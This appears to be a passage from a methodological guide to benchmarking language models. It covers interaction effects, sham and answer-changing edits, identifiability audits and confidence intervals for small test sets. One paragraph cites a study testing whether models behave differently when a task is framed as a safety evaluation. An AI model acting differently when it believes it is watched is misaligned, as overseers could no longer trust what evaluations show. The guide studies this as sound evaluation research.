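- The assistant goes through the same two steps in every cell.
- Across items, success at finding and success at calculating are uncorrelated. Otherwise the product rule can hold for every item and still fail for the averages.

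Without the last assumption, average scores can match the additive prediction even when each item follows the product rule exactly. Suppose long records hurt only half the items, cutting success on those from 0.90 to 0.30, and extra steps hurt only the other half, cutting it from 0.90 to 0.70. The averages are 0.90 with neither change, 0.60 with the long record and 0.80 with the extra steps, just as for Model C. With both changes, half the items succeed at a rate of 0.30 and half at 0.70, which averages 0.50, as the additive rule predicts. Sternberg's remedy is to take logarithms before averaging, but this doesn't work for single pass-or-fail runs, because a failure scores zero and zero has no logarithm.

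Model C succeeds on 0.40 of the items with both changes, and a mixture of items can't explain a figure that low. For any item with success rate *p*, let *x* and *y* be the shares of its successes that remain after adding the long record and the extra steps, respectively. The product rule predicts *pxy* and the additive rule predicts *p*(*x* + *y* − 1). The product prediction is higher by *p*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is never negative as long as neither change makes the item easier. Any mixture of such items must therefore average at least 0.50. Model C falls below that, so at least one of the other assumptions must be wrong, most likely the assumption that a long record doesn't affect calculation.

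### The same four numbers on three scales

The percentage-point and logarithmic scales both show an interaction in Model C's results. A third common scale uses the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures. Success rates of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80 correspond to odds of 9, 1.5 and 4. The long record divides the odds by 6, and the extra steps divide them by 2.25. Dividing 9 by both gives odds of 0.667, a success rate of exactly 0.40.

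| Scale | Prediction for both changes together | Actual result | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | yes |
| Logarithm of success rate | 0.533 | 0.40 | yes |
| Log-odds | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |

Two testers can draw different conclusions from the same results without either making an arithmetic mistake. One who works in percentage points would report that long records and long calculations make each other worse. Another who fits a logistic regression, the standard model for pass-or-fail data, would report no interaction because that model works in log-odds.

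The missing interaction on the log-odds scale suggests that both changes affect the same capability. Their effects on log-odds add when both changes load the same process and success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the load grows. Sternberg discusses an experiment on detecting faint striped patterns in which this happened. When two patterns had similar stripe widths, adding one to the other worked like raising the contrast of a single pattern, and their effects on the odds of missing it multiplied. Sternberg knew of no plausible arrangement of two separate processes, each affected by one of the changes, that would give this result.

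For pairs with very different stripe widths, the results fitted two separate detectors. A person misses such a pair only if both detectors miss, so the probabilities of failure multiply. The shop example would be similar if each record also printed a total, and the assistant could either read it or add up the entries. If the long record affected only one of these methods and the extra steps only the other, the failure rate with both changes would be 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 0.80, and the success rate would be 0.20.

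Completely separate processes can therefore produce a success rate above the additive prediction of 0.50 or far below it, depending on whether the task needs both processes or either one. Neither an interaction nor its absence shows by itself whether two changes strain the same capability or separate ones. Testers have to state and justify the combination rule they assume. Model C's exact match on the log-odds scale is also weak evidence for a single process, because four cells allow only one prediction to be checked.

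Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that a probability of responding is interesting only for what it reveals about an underlying process, so researchers must specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) repeated the warning in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* because most of their peers seemed unaware of it. They borrow Loftus's example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14. Both changes add 10 kilometres an hour but save different amounts of time, so whether there is an interaction depends on whether one measures speed or time.

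An interaction is removable if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps the results in the same order. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, only crossover interactions, in which the direction of an effect reverses, survive every such change. Model C's interaction is removable because long records lower its success on both one-step and four-step items. It would cross over if long records hurt on one-step items but helped on four-step ones. *Buy three but get only two* goes further and argues that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two analysis can never be interpreted. For Model C, that is the interaction between length and steps.

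The extra ten-point loss still matters to the shop, and percentage points are the right scale for counting wrong answers. The problem is using those ten points as evidence about how the model works.

### Floors and ceilings

Scores near 0% or 100% distort comparisons further. Suppose Model D gets 50% of one-step items right with a short record and 20% with a long one, and its scores for four-step items are 6% and 2%. Long records lower its score by 30 points on one-step items and by only 4 on four-step items. The smaller drop doesn't show that length matters less on harder items, because the four-step score had only 6 points to lose (a floor effect). It fell by two thirds, a slightly larger share than the 60% lost on one-step items.

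Ceiling effects occur at the top of the scale. If Model D got 99% of a different set of items right with either change, the testers could not tell whether the changes were harmless or the items were too easy to reveal the harm. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat floors and ceilings as extreme cases of the general problem with scales, which can also arise when no score is near either limit.

High scores also make it hard to choose between combination rules. In one of Schweickert and colleagues' experiments, people memorised two lists and judged whether a word or letter had been on either. The lists had three or six items, and people had either just seen the relevant list again or had to recall it from long-term memory. They were right 90% to 98% of the time. The product rule fitted these results well, but so did addition, because the product rule predicted an interaction of only 0.001. When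 people also had to time an interval, the product rule fitted better, though it still predicted an interaction of only 0.002.

The expression *p*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) shows how large this problem is. For Model C, which loses a third of its successes to long records and a ninth to extra steps, the product and additive predictions differ by 3.3 points. If each change removed only 5% of successes, they would differ by less than a quarter of a point, which is too little to detect with a benchmark of ordinary size. Testers who want to learn how two difficulties combine should choose base items that the model usually gets right, and changes strong enough to bring its scores down to the middle of the range.

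### The dispute over additive factors

Sternberg's additive-factor method, introduced in 1969, uses reaction times to look for stages of mental processing. *Reading Aloud* summarises the usual reasoning: if two changes have additive effects on the average reaction time, they influence separate stages, and if they interact, they influence at least one stage in common. The method was made for models in which each stage finishes before passing on its result. In a cascaded model, later processes begin as soon as they receive partial output from earlier ones.

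Critics pointed out that additive effects don't require stages. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, agreed and cited several examples, including versions of the cascaded model that come close to additivity. He replied that additivity supports the hypothesis of stages without implying it. In all the rival models that had been shown to give additive effects, the effects were still additive because the experimental factors selectively influenced distinct processes. Additivity could therefore be good evidence for separate processes even where it was poor evidence that they ran one after another.

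Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney had argued that a single process could also produce additive effects. In their experiment, people named the colour of a printed word, which was harder if the word named a different colour. Making the colour paler slowed people by about the same amount whether or not the word matched. Stafford and Gurney said their simulation of a single process reproduced this. Sternberg found that in the simulation's output, the delay due to a mismatched word, compared with a neutral one, varied from 1.00 to 1.77 units across the levels of colour strength. The delay would have been constant if the effects were additive.

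Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, made the more general objection that "additive factors do not imply modules." The paper appeared in a special issue of *Cognitive Neuropsychology* on Sternberg's work. Suppose two changes both add to a single quantity, such as overall difficulty, and one process responds in proportion to it. Their effects will be additive even though there is only one process. If the measure follows an S-shaped curve instead, the same process can produce an interaction. If the process's response rises and then falls as difficulty grows, it can even produce a crossover. So a crossover doesn't prove that there are two processes, even though it survives every change of scale.

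An interaction between the effects of two changes does not prove that both act on the same process. In *Modular processes in mind and brain*, Sternberg notes that two changes may act on separate processes and still have interacting effects on reaction time. This can happen if the processes run in parallel, or if both changes also affect a third process.

Sternberg and Henson agree that additivity does not prove that processes are separate, but they disagree about how much it should count when a simple one-process explanation is available. Sternberg has a good reason to expect reaction times to add, since the durations of successive steps do add up. There is no comparable reason to expect this of benchmark scores. An assistant that writes out the order's entries and then adds them works in something like stages, but there is little reason to assume this of one that answers immediately. Henson's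 more cautious view therefore seems better suited to language models.

Henson's solution is to use at least two measures. The pattern in the table of selective influence is strong evidence against a single process if the "stays the same" results are convincing. Another pattern that gives strong evidence is a reversed association, in which two measures change in the same direction over one range of conditions and in opposite directions over another. For example, copying and calculating might both get worse as the record grows from five to twenty orders, and then copying might get worse again at fifty orders while calculating improves. No single underlying quantity could explain both sets of scores if each measure consistently rises or consistently falls with it. Henson adds that when processes feed into one another, such a pattern shows only that at least two exist somewhere in the system,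 not which measure belongs to which process.

### Testing selectivity in practice

The most useful thing the shop's testers can do is measure each step directly, on the same items and in all the cells they want to explain. For the calculation test, they should repeat the correct entries beside the question but leave the rest of the record in place. If they removed the record, they would also remove any effect that length has on calculation. Suppose Model C gives these results:

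| | Short record, one step | Long record, one step | Short record, four steps | Long record, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the entries correctly | 98% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Gets the total right, given the entries | 92% | 67% | 82% | 44% |
| Product of the two | 90% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The products match Model C's success rates on the original test. Extra steps lower only the calculation score, so that axis is selective. Longer records lower the copying score by 8 points and the one-step calculation score by 25, so the length axis is not selective, and most of the drop on it comes from a capability it was not meant to test.

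Training Model C to find orders more reliably would therefore recover only a small part of the loss. A search step that passes on only order 1042 should still help a lot, because it shortens the record for both steps. Du and colleagues tried something similar with Mistral-7B, another small open model, by having it recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its success rate on grade-school word problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

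That result also shows a weakness of direct measures. Asking a model to recite the facts can change how it approaches the task, so a model that copies the facts correctly in a separate run may not have found them when it answered the question. Du and colleagues measured recitation and problem-solving in separate runs for this reason, but they could not observe what the model retrieved while it was solving. In the shop's table, the products match the original success rates, which is some reassurance. If the products had been much higher, the testers would have to suspect that their measures made the steps easier or that something else was going wrong between the steps.

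The testers should also use two different perturbations for each capability. To make finding harder without lengthening the record, they could keep five orders but give them similar numbers, such as 1024, 1042 and 1402. If Model C is bad at finding things, it should do badly here too; if it does well, something else probably causes its trouble with long records. Two perturbations aimed at the same capability are unlikely to have all the same side effects, so a drop on both is more convincing than a larger drop on one.

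The different fillers that Du and colleagues used are a partial example. Essays, blank space and masked tokens all lengthened the input, and Llama and Mistral lost accuracy with each, but the size of the loss varied considerably. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama's success on coding problems fell by 19.4 points when the filler was blank and by 50 when it was masked. The consistent drop supports an effect of length, but none of these figures is a reliable estimate of its size. Masking is also unusual and may cause difficulties of its own.

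Finally, the testers can check tasks that shouldn't be affected, such as stating the shop's opening hours when the instructions give them in a sentence just before the question. This takes no arithmetic and no search through the orders. If a long record lowers success here too, length is impairing something more general, and the testers shouldn't attribute the whole drop on order questions to finding or calculating. The control question must be hard enough for its score to fall, or a ceiling effect will hide the problem. In Du and colleagues' masked tests, Llama and Mistral lost accuracy on addition, word problems, general knowledge and coding, which is hard to explain as a weakness in any one of those skills.

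## Does an unchanged score mean the model understood the change?

Model C averages 67.5% whether customers write "What did order 1042 cost?" or "Could you tell me how much I ended up paying for order 1042?" The unchanged score doesn't prove that it understands both requests. A model could find the number 1042, add up that order's charges and ignore the rest of the request. It would do equally well with either wording, because the correct answer is 44 dollars both times.

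Rewording is an answer-preserving change, meaning the correct response stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues called a test made of such changes an invariance test. Invariance tests are easy to make because they need no answer key. Testers only check that the model's answer stays the same, so a model that ignores the altered text will always pass.

### Equal scores, different answers

Testers should first check whether the individual answers stayed the same, because gains and losses can cancel out. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then renamed the answer options and asked again. The model got 39 right both times, but 11 answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers also changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt exactly, so some of the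 11 changes probably came from ordinary variation between runs. The researchers picked this example after collecting the data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found the same pattern in logic problems. They edited premises, for example by changing an "or" to an "and", and used a theorem prover to keep only the edits that left the conclusion unchanged. On FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems, Gemma3-27B's accuracy went from 81% to 82% after one edit, but its answers to 16% of the edited problems switched between right and wrong.

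### Edits that should change the answer

If every answer stays the same, the model may have understood the change or ignored it, and the testers can't tell which. To find out, they need changes that alter the correct answer. They could ask, "What did order 1042 cost without delivery?" The correct answer is now 40 dollars, but a model that always reports the total will still answer 44. This edit doesn't have perfectly selective influence, because it also removes the need to add the delivery charge. But that only makes the question easier, so poor arithmetic can't explain why a model gets the original question right and the edited one wrong.

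In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) showed that results for the two kinds of edit can differ widely. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on puzzles made of sentences like "Every X is a Y", using a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with hidden ones. Each puzzle ends in a question with two possible answers. They altered one sentence in each of 345 puzzles, once so that the correct answer stayed the same and once so that it changed to the other option.

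| | Answer-preserving edit | Answer-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training (epoch 15) | 79.4% | 62.6% |
| Late in training (epoch 48) | 96.8% | 20.9% |

Anyone who tracked only the first column would have seen steady improvement while the model was getting worse at following changes to the puzzles. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, the low figure doesn't prove that the model was ignoring the changes, because the altered puzzles may simply have been hard for it. With only two options, a wrong answer is nearly always the old answer, so we can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

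When a test has more than two possible answers, testers can look at which wrong answer the model gave. In Thatikonda and colleagues' single-edit tests on FOLIO, Gemma3-27B gained 3.6 points when the edit preserved the answer and lost 23.3 when the edit changed it. It gave the original answer to 27.5% of the problems whose answer had changed. Qwen3-4B lost almost as much, 22.7 points, but gave the original answer only 15.9% of the time, which was not significantly above the researchers' threshold of 10%. The researchers suspect that Qwen struggled with the reasoning rather than falling back on a remembered answer. However, FOLIO has only three possible answers, so a model that gets the reasoning wrong will often give the original answer by chance, and Gemma's 27.5% probably includes some such cases.

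Larger models can also respond to a familiar text instead of the one they are given. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and still leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on 30 familiar riddles and 50.7% on altered versions. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the familiar riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

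Memorization seems to be part of the reason. When a model could complete a familiar riddle almost word for word from its opening, it tended to do better on that riddle and worse on the altered version. Some robot models similarly carry on with a familiar task whatever instruction they receive. The gap between the familiar and altered riddles may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning and the cowboy question still ends with "How is that possible?", which invites a trick answer.

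### Why a test also needs sham edits

Testing only with edits that change the answer would reward models that change their answers too readily. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams. Half the problems were impossible because the beam carried more than it could bear, and the right response to those was to decline to give a full solution. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 20 possible problems but rejected none of the 20 impossible ones, even though it usually calculated the limit correctly when asked for that alone. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible problems but solved only two of the possible ones. A test with only one kind of problem would have made one of these models look excellent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol got all 40 right. The possible and impossible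 beams were separate random designs, not edited versions of each other, so the results show a model's general tendency but not its response to a particular edit.

A sham edit is an answer-preserving change that serves as the control for an answer-changing one. It should alter the text in the same way and to the same extent, but leave the correct answer alone. For "without delivery", the shop's testers could use "What did order 1042 cost with delivery?" Here is what three kinds of model would answer, in dollars:

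| | Plain request | Reworded request | "...without delivery?" | "...with delivery?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the request | 44 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Always gives the total | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Drops the charge whenever the request mentions delivery | 44 | 44 | 40 | 40 |

The first two columns are the same for all three models. The answer-changing request identifies the model that always gives the total, and the sham identifies the one that reacts to the word "delivery".

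*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) reports the two kinds of mistake separately, counting only problems that the model first answered correctly. Inertia is the share of answers it keeps when they should change, and over-flip is the share it changes when they should stay. Qwen3-1.7B had 60% inertia and no over-flip, while Phi-4-mini had 20% and 10%. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 20 to 30 problems. They can also mislead if the models' answers aren't shown. For example, Qwen3-0.6B also had no over-flip, but it answered "uncertain" to every edited problem.

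### Auditing a test before running it

The shop's table is a small version of what *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls an identifiability audit. Testers can do one on paper before running any model.

Luo and colleagues used logic problems, each with facts, rules and a statement that is true, false or unknown given those facts and rules. A solver program works out the correct answer. Each problem has a base version, a target version with an edit that changes the answer, and a sham version. The model chooses A, B or C, and there are six ways to assign these letters to the three answers. Testers can read its choice by taking the letter it writes or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the three letters. Combining the versions, letter assignments and ways to read the choice gives 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 cells per problem.

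The audit has four steps:

1. **Define the property of interest.** In this case, a model has the property if it answers the base version correctly, gives the new correct answer to the target version and keeps its base answer on the sham version. It must do so with every letter assignment and both ways of reading its choice.
2. **List possible behaviours.** The list should include behaviours that testers could mistake for the property.
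3. **List the observations.** For each cell that the test will include, the testers write down what each behaviour would produce.
4. **Look for collisions.** A collision is a pair of behaviours that produce identical observations although only one of them has the property.

A test identifies the property exactly when there are no collisions. Two behaviours that collide produce identical data, so any analysis must give them the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Without collisions, behaviours that produce the same observations either all have the property or all lack it, so the testers can read the verdict from the pattern of observations.

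Luo and colleagues programmed seven artificial behaviours. One has the property. The other six are repeating the base answer after any edit, changing the answer after any edit, always choosing the same letter, updating correctly with only some letter assignments, and two behaviours whose success depends on how testers read the choice. The researchers then added observations in stages:

| Observations | Cells | Distinguishable classes | Collisions |
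|---|---|---|---|
| Base version only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Target version added | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sham version added | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second way of reading added | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All six letter assignments added | 36 | 7 | 0 |

All seven behaviours give the same correct answer on the base items, so these items alone can't distinguish the ideal behaviour from the other six. Adding the target version separates three of the six from the ideal, including the one that repeats its base answer. Adding the sham version then separates the behaviour that changes its answer after any edit. The last to be separated is the behaviour that works for only some letter assignments. Luo and colleagues also removed each of the four additions from the full set in turn, and each time at least one behaviour again became indistinguishable from the ideal.

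Running more base items would not remove any of the six collisions, because all seven behaviours would give identical answers even to a million problems. The testers could estimate base accuracy very precisely but would have no more reason than before to favour one explanation over another. Aliased effects have the same problem, which is why Sengupta's second round of training could not separate them. More data reduces random error, but collisions come from the choice of questions, so testers can remove them only by asking different ones.

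### From 36 cells to two

Once the testers know where the behaviours differ, they can look for a smaller test. For each unwanted behaviour, they list the cells where its answer would differ from the ideal one. The test must include at least one cell from every list. Mathematicians call the smallest selection that does this a minimum hitting set.

In the shop's table, the list for the model that always gives the total contains only the "without delivery" request, and the list for the model that reacts to "delivery" contains only the "with delivery" request. The plain and reworded requests are on neither list, so the minimum is the "with delivery" and "without delivery" requests.

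Luo and colleagues' 36 cells can also be reduced to two. Each of the 26 pairs that work combines a target cell, where testers take the letter the model writes, with a sham cell, where they compare probabilities. This is consistent with the finding that all four additions are necessary, because one cell can include several additions. The target cell in each pair also uses a letter assignment other than the original one, so the pair includes all four.

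A real test should still include more than the minimum. Without the base version, testers can't tell a model that ignores the edit from one that can't solve the problem at all. Real models also lack the perfect consistency of the seven behaviours. When Luo and colleagues added a behaviour that sometimes acts like the ideal one and sometimes repeats its base answer, they could distinguish it from the others but couldn't determine exactly how often it did each.

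### What the audit found and assumed

Luo and colleagues used the three versions to test two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a pilot with 24 problems, the models answered 40.3% of base versions correctly, but responded correctly to all three versions in only 5.6% of cases. The pilot exaggerated the difficulty in two ways. The models failed to give a valid choice in almost a third of cases. Every target edit also changed the correct answer to "unknown", so a model that simply tended not to choose "unknown" would have seemed to ignore the edits.

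A later test restricted the models to valid choices and balanced the six possible changes among true, false and unknown across 48 problems. Base accuracy was 62.0%, but the models responded correctly to all three versions in 32.4% of cases. On a second set of problems with different vocabulary, the figures were 64.6% and 33.1%. The second figure in each pair can't exceed the first, because a case counts only if the base answer is also correct, but that rule doesn't by itself require a fall of nearly half.

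The 32.4% comes from scoring each letter assignment and each way of reading separately, so it is still a more lenient measure than the property in the audit. In the pilot, neither model passed all 36 cells on any problem.

When the models in the pilot got the base version right, they kept the answer after 91.8% of sham edits but gave the new correct answer after only 16.8% of target edits. This suggests that they mostly failed at updating the answer, although a tendency to avoid "unknown" may explain some of the failures.

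The target and sham edits also differ in more than their effect on the answer. In the pilot, a target edit replaces a fact that supports the conclusion, while a sham edit adds an unrelated fact, and the two differ in length and wording. Two reviewers checked 96 edited problems without seeing the expected answers and agreed on every one, but this confirms only that the answer key is right. A model might still do worse on the target versions because of these differences in the text, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning. The "with" and "without" versions of the shop problem are much closer to a fair comparison.

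An audit's guarantee also covers only the behaviours on its list. Suppose a model drops the delivery charge whenever a request contains the word "without". It would pass all four of the shop's requests, but it would answer 44 to "What did order 1042 cost, not counting delivery?" The testers could add this behaviour and request to the table, but they can't list every way of failing. A two-cell test is especially vulnerable because the testers chose its cells only to catch known behaviours.

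### Subtracting the effect of editing

Sham edits also help testers measure how strongly a model responds to a particular change in meaning. Changing the meaning also changes the text, and the model may be responding to that. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. A sham edit that paraphrased a single sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone is not evidence of gender bias.

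Yang and colleagues therefore compare every targeted edit with a meaning-preserving baseline, usually a paraphrase. For each item, they calculate

Δ = *d*(original, targeted edit) − *d*(original, paraphrase),

where *d* measures how far the model's output moved. In the simplest version, *d* is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. The average of Δ over all items is the effect beyond that of editing as such. For the gender swap it is 14.9 − 14.1 = 0.8 percentage points.

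The ideal excess depends on whether the edit should change the answer. Gender made no difference to the correct answer in these cases, so the excess should be near zero. For the shop's "without delivery" request, it should be near 100 points. If Model C changes 75% of its answers after that request and 10% after the sham, the excess is 65 points. The excess is zero both for a model that never changes its answer and for one that changes it after every edit, including the sham, so the testers should report the two rates as well as the difference. They also need to check that the new answers are correct, since a model that switches from 44 to 52 has changed its answer but not understood the request.

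Subtraction is correct only if the effects of the new meaning and the new text add up, and they may not. An answer that changes because of the new meaning can't change again because of the new text. If the two effects are independent, and a share *x* of answers changes because of the meaning, then *x* + (1 − *x*) × 0.10 = 0.75, which gives *x* = 0.72 instead of the 0.65 from subtraction. The correction grows as sham edits change the answer more often.

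The baseline edit should also be about as large as the targeted one. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of text they paraphrased in clinical cases from 5% to 60%, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to one triage question that changed rose from 6% to 14%. In their main tests, they had a language model paraphrase about as much of the text as the targeted edit had changed. Rerunning the original prompt is a weaker baseline because it captures only the randomness of the model's output. Targeted edits had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14, their effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing.

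This baseline can cast doubt on published findings. MedPerturb, an earlier study, reported that changes to patients' gender and writing style influenced models' medical decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated part of it on 100 cases with two Llama models, and only five of 120 tests were statistically significant. All five were tests of the smaller model with expressive language, such as exclamations. The tests could have missed a gender bias, because the sample was small and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high. But the method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, it changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

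Counting changed answers misses shifts in a model's confidence, even considerable ones such as a drop from 95% to 85% sure of "yes". Yang and colleagues found such a shift when they asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. They then coded swaps to female as +1 and swaps to male as −1, and used regression to estimate how the direction of the swap affected the log-odds of "professor". A swap to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, a small but clear bias. This analysis requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

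A single paraphrase may also be unusually easy or confusing. Testers can reduce this risk by combining every version of the edit with several wordings, as in a factorial design. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes the task as a safety evaluation. They wrote two paraphrases of each task and presented each one in three ways, as an evaluation, a live request from a user and a neutral request. Averaging over the paraphrases makes the result depend less on either one, and comparing them shows how much wording matters when the framing stays the same.

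## How much can thirty items on one axis tell you?

So far we have treated Model C's success rates as exact, but testers often have only a few dozen items per condition. Suppose the shop's testers write 30 base items and Model C gets 27 right. When they lengthen the records in the same 30 items, it gets 18 right. These scores match the 90% and 60% in the earlier table, but a different set of 30 items would probably have given somewhat different scores.

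Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. This fits the shop's case, since it wants to know how Model C will do on orders that customers haven't asked about yet. If the shop cared only about one run on these 30 items, it would need no statistics, because 27 correct would be the whole answer.

### The usual interval

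A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The share that it actually captures is its coverage. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results varies from sample to sample in a roughly bell-shaped curve. If *p* is the share of *n* items that the model got right, the interval is

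*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's score and the true rate. For 27 of 30 it is √(0.9 × 0.1/30) = 0.055, so the interval runs from 79% to 101%, which is above the maximum possible score. For 30 of 30 the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. But a model that fails 5% of the time would get 30 items in a row right about one time in five.

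Cutting the first interval off at 100% doesn't fix the problem. If Model C's true rate is 90% and the testers repeatedly draw new sets of 30 items, their intervals will include 90% only 81% of the time. The formula estimates the error from the observed score, so a lucky sample looks more precise than it is. Samples with 29 or 30 correct occur 18% of the time, and both give intervals entirely above 90%.

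### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, calculates the error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed score. It keeps every rate *θ* for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*), of *θ*. Solving for *θ* gives the two ends, with *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

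For a score of 27 out of 30, the centre is (0.900 + 0.064)/1.128 = 0.855 and the half-width is 0.111, so the interval runs from 74% to 97%. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%. The centre is closer to 50% than the score is, which keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. When the true rate is 90%, intervals calculated this way from 30 items contain it 97% of the time.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. For a score of 27 out of 30, the lower end is the true rate at which a model would get 27 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get 27 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Over repeated tests, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than they need to be to meet that guarantee.

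A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible. After *s* correct answers out of *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*). For 27 of 30 this is Beta(28, 4), and the interval is its middle 95%. The same distribution also gives an 89% probability that Model C's true rate is above 80%.

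| Method | 27 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 79% to 101% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74% to 97% | 89% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73% to 98% | 88% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74% to 96% | 89% to 99.9% |

The last three rows are similar, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the first. Wilson is a good default for a single pass-or-fail score. Clopper-Pearson suits claims where an interval that is too narrow would do real harm, such as that an assistant almost never issues a wrong refund. The Bayesian interval is best when testers need the probability of some further event or have a prior they can defend.

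*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the coverage of different intervals across many sample sizes and success rates. Coverage is consistently below 95% for the usual interval and almost always above 95% for Clopper-Pearson. Wilson's coverage is mostly within 2.5 points of 95%, and its lowest value is 89%, for 11 items and a true success rate of 95%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson for computer-use agents because the usual interval has poor coverage with few runs or extreme success rates, while Wilson's stays close to the intended level with as few as three runs.

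All these intervals assume that the marks are right. The shop can check a dollar amount automatically, but many testers have a second language model grade the answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated experiments graded this way and found that treating the judge's scores as correct produced too many false findings. On five-point ratings, the risk was greatest when the judge's agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail marks, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. The remedy is to have people grade a random subset, use it to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the results. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this.

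### How far coverage falls short

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for "central limit theorem"). They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

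With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 87% with 30 items, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. When every success rate is equally likely, every possible score is too, so half of all three-item tests end with none or all correct. Those scores produce zero-width intervals, which always miss the true rate.

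Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. Testers make one by drawing many new samples from their results with replacement and measuring how much the score varies. If all 30 results are successes, every new sample will contain only successes, so the interval also has zero width.

Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well. The comparison favours the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that those intervals assume, which guarantees the right average coverage. When they also tried true rates concentrated in narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals became too wide for small samples but generally contained the true rate at least as often as the usual intervals did.

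Their advice depends on how the data arose:

- **One model, independent items:** use a Wilson or Bayesian interval.
- **Two models, different items:** use a Bayesian interval for the difference in success rates or for the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of success divided by the other's. Fisher's exact test, the standard alternative for the odds ratio, tends to give intervals that are too wide.
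- **Two models, the same items:** use a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two sets of results.
- **Items in related groups:** use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every size.

The third case also covers one model tested on the same items before and after a perturbation.

Miller had recommended standard errors from the central limit theorem a few months earlier, and considered bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate was complicated. The advice was for tests with "a large number of questions", and Miller suggested that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works well with thousands of items. They also agree that benchmark scores need error bars, that comparisons on the same questions should be paired, and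 that related questions need special treatment.

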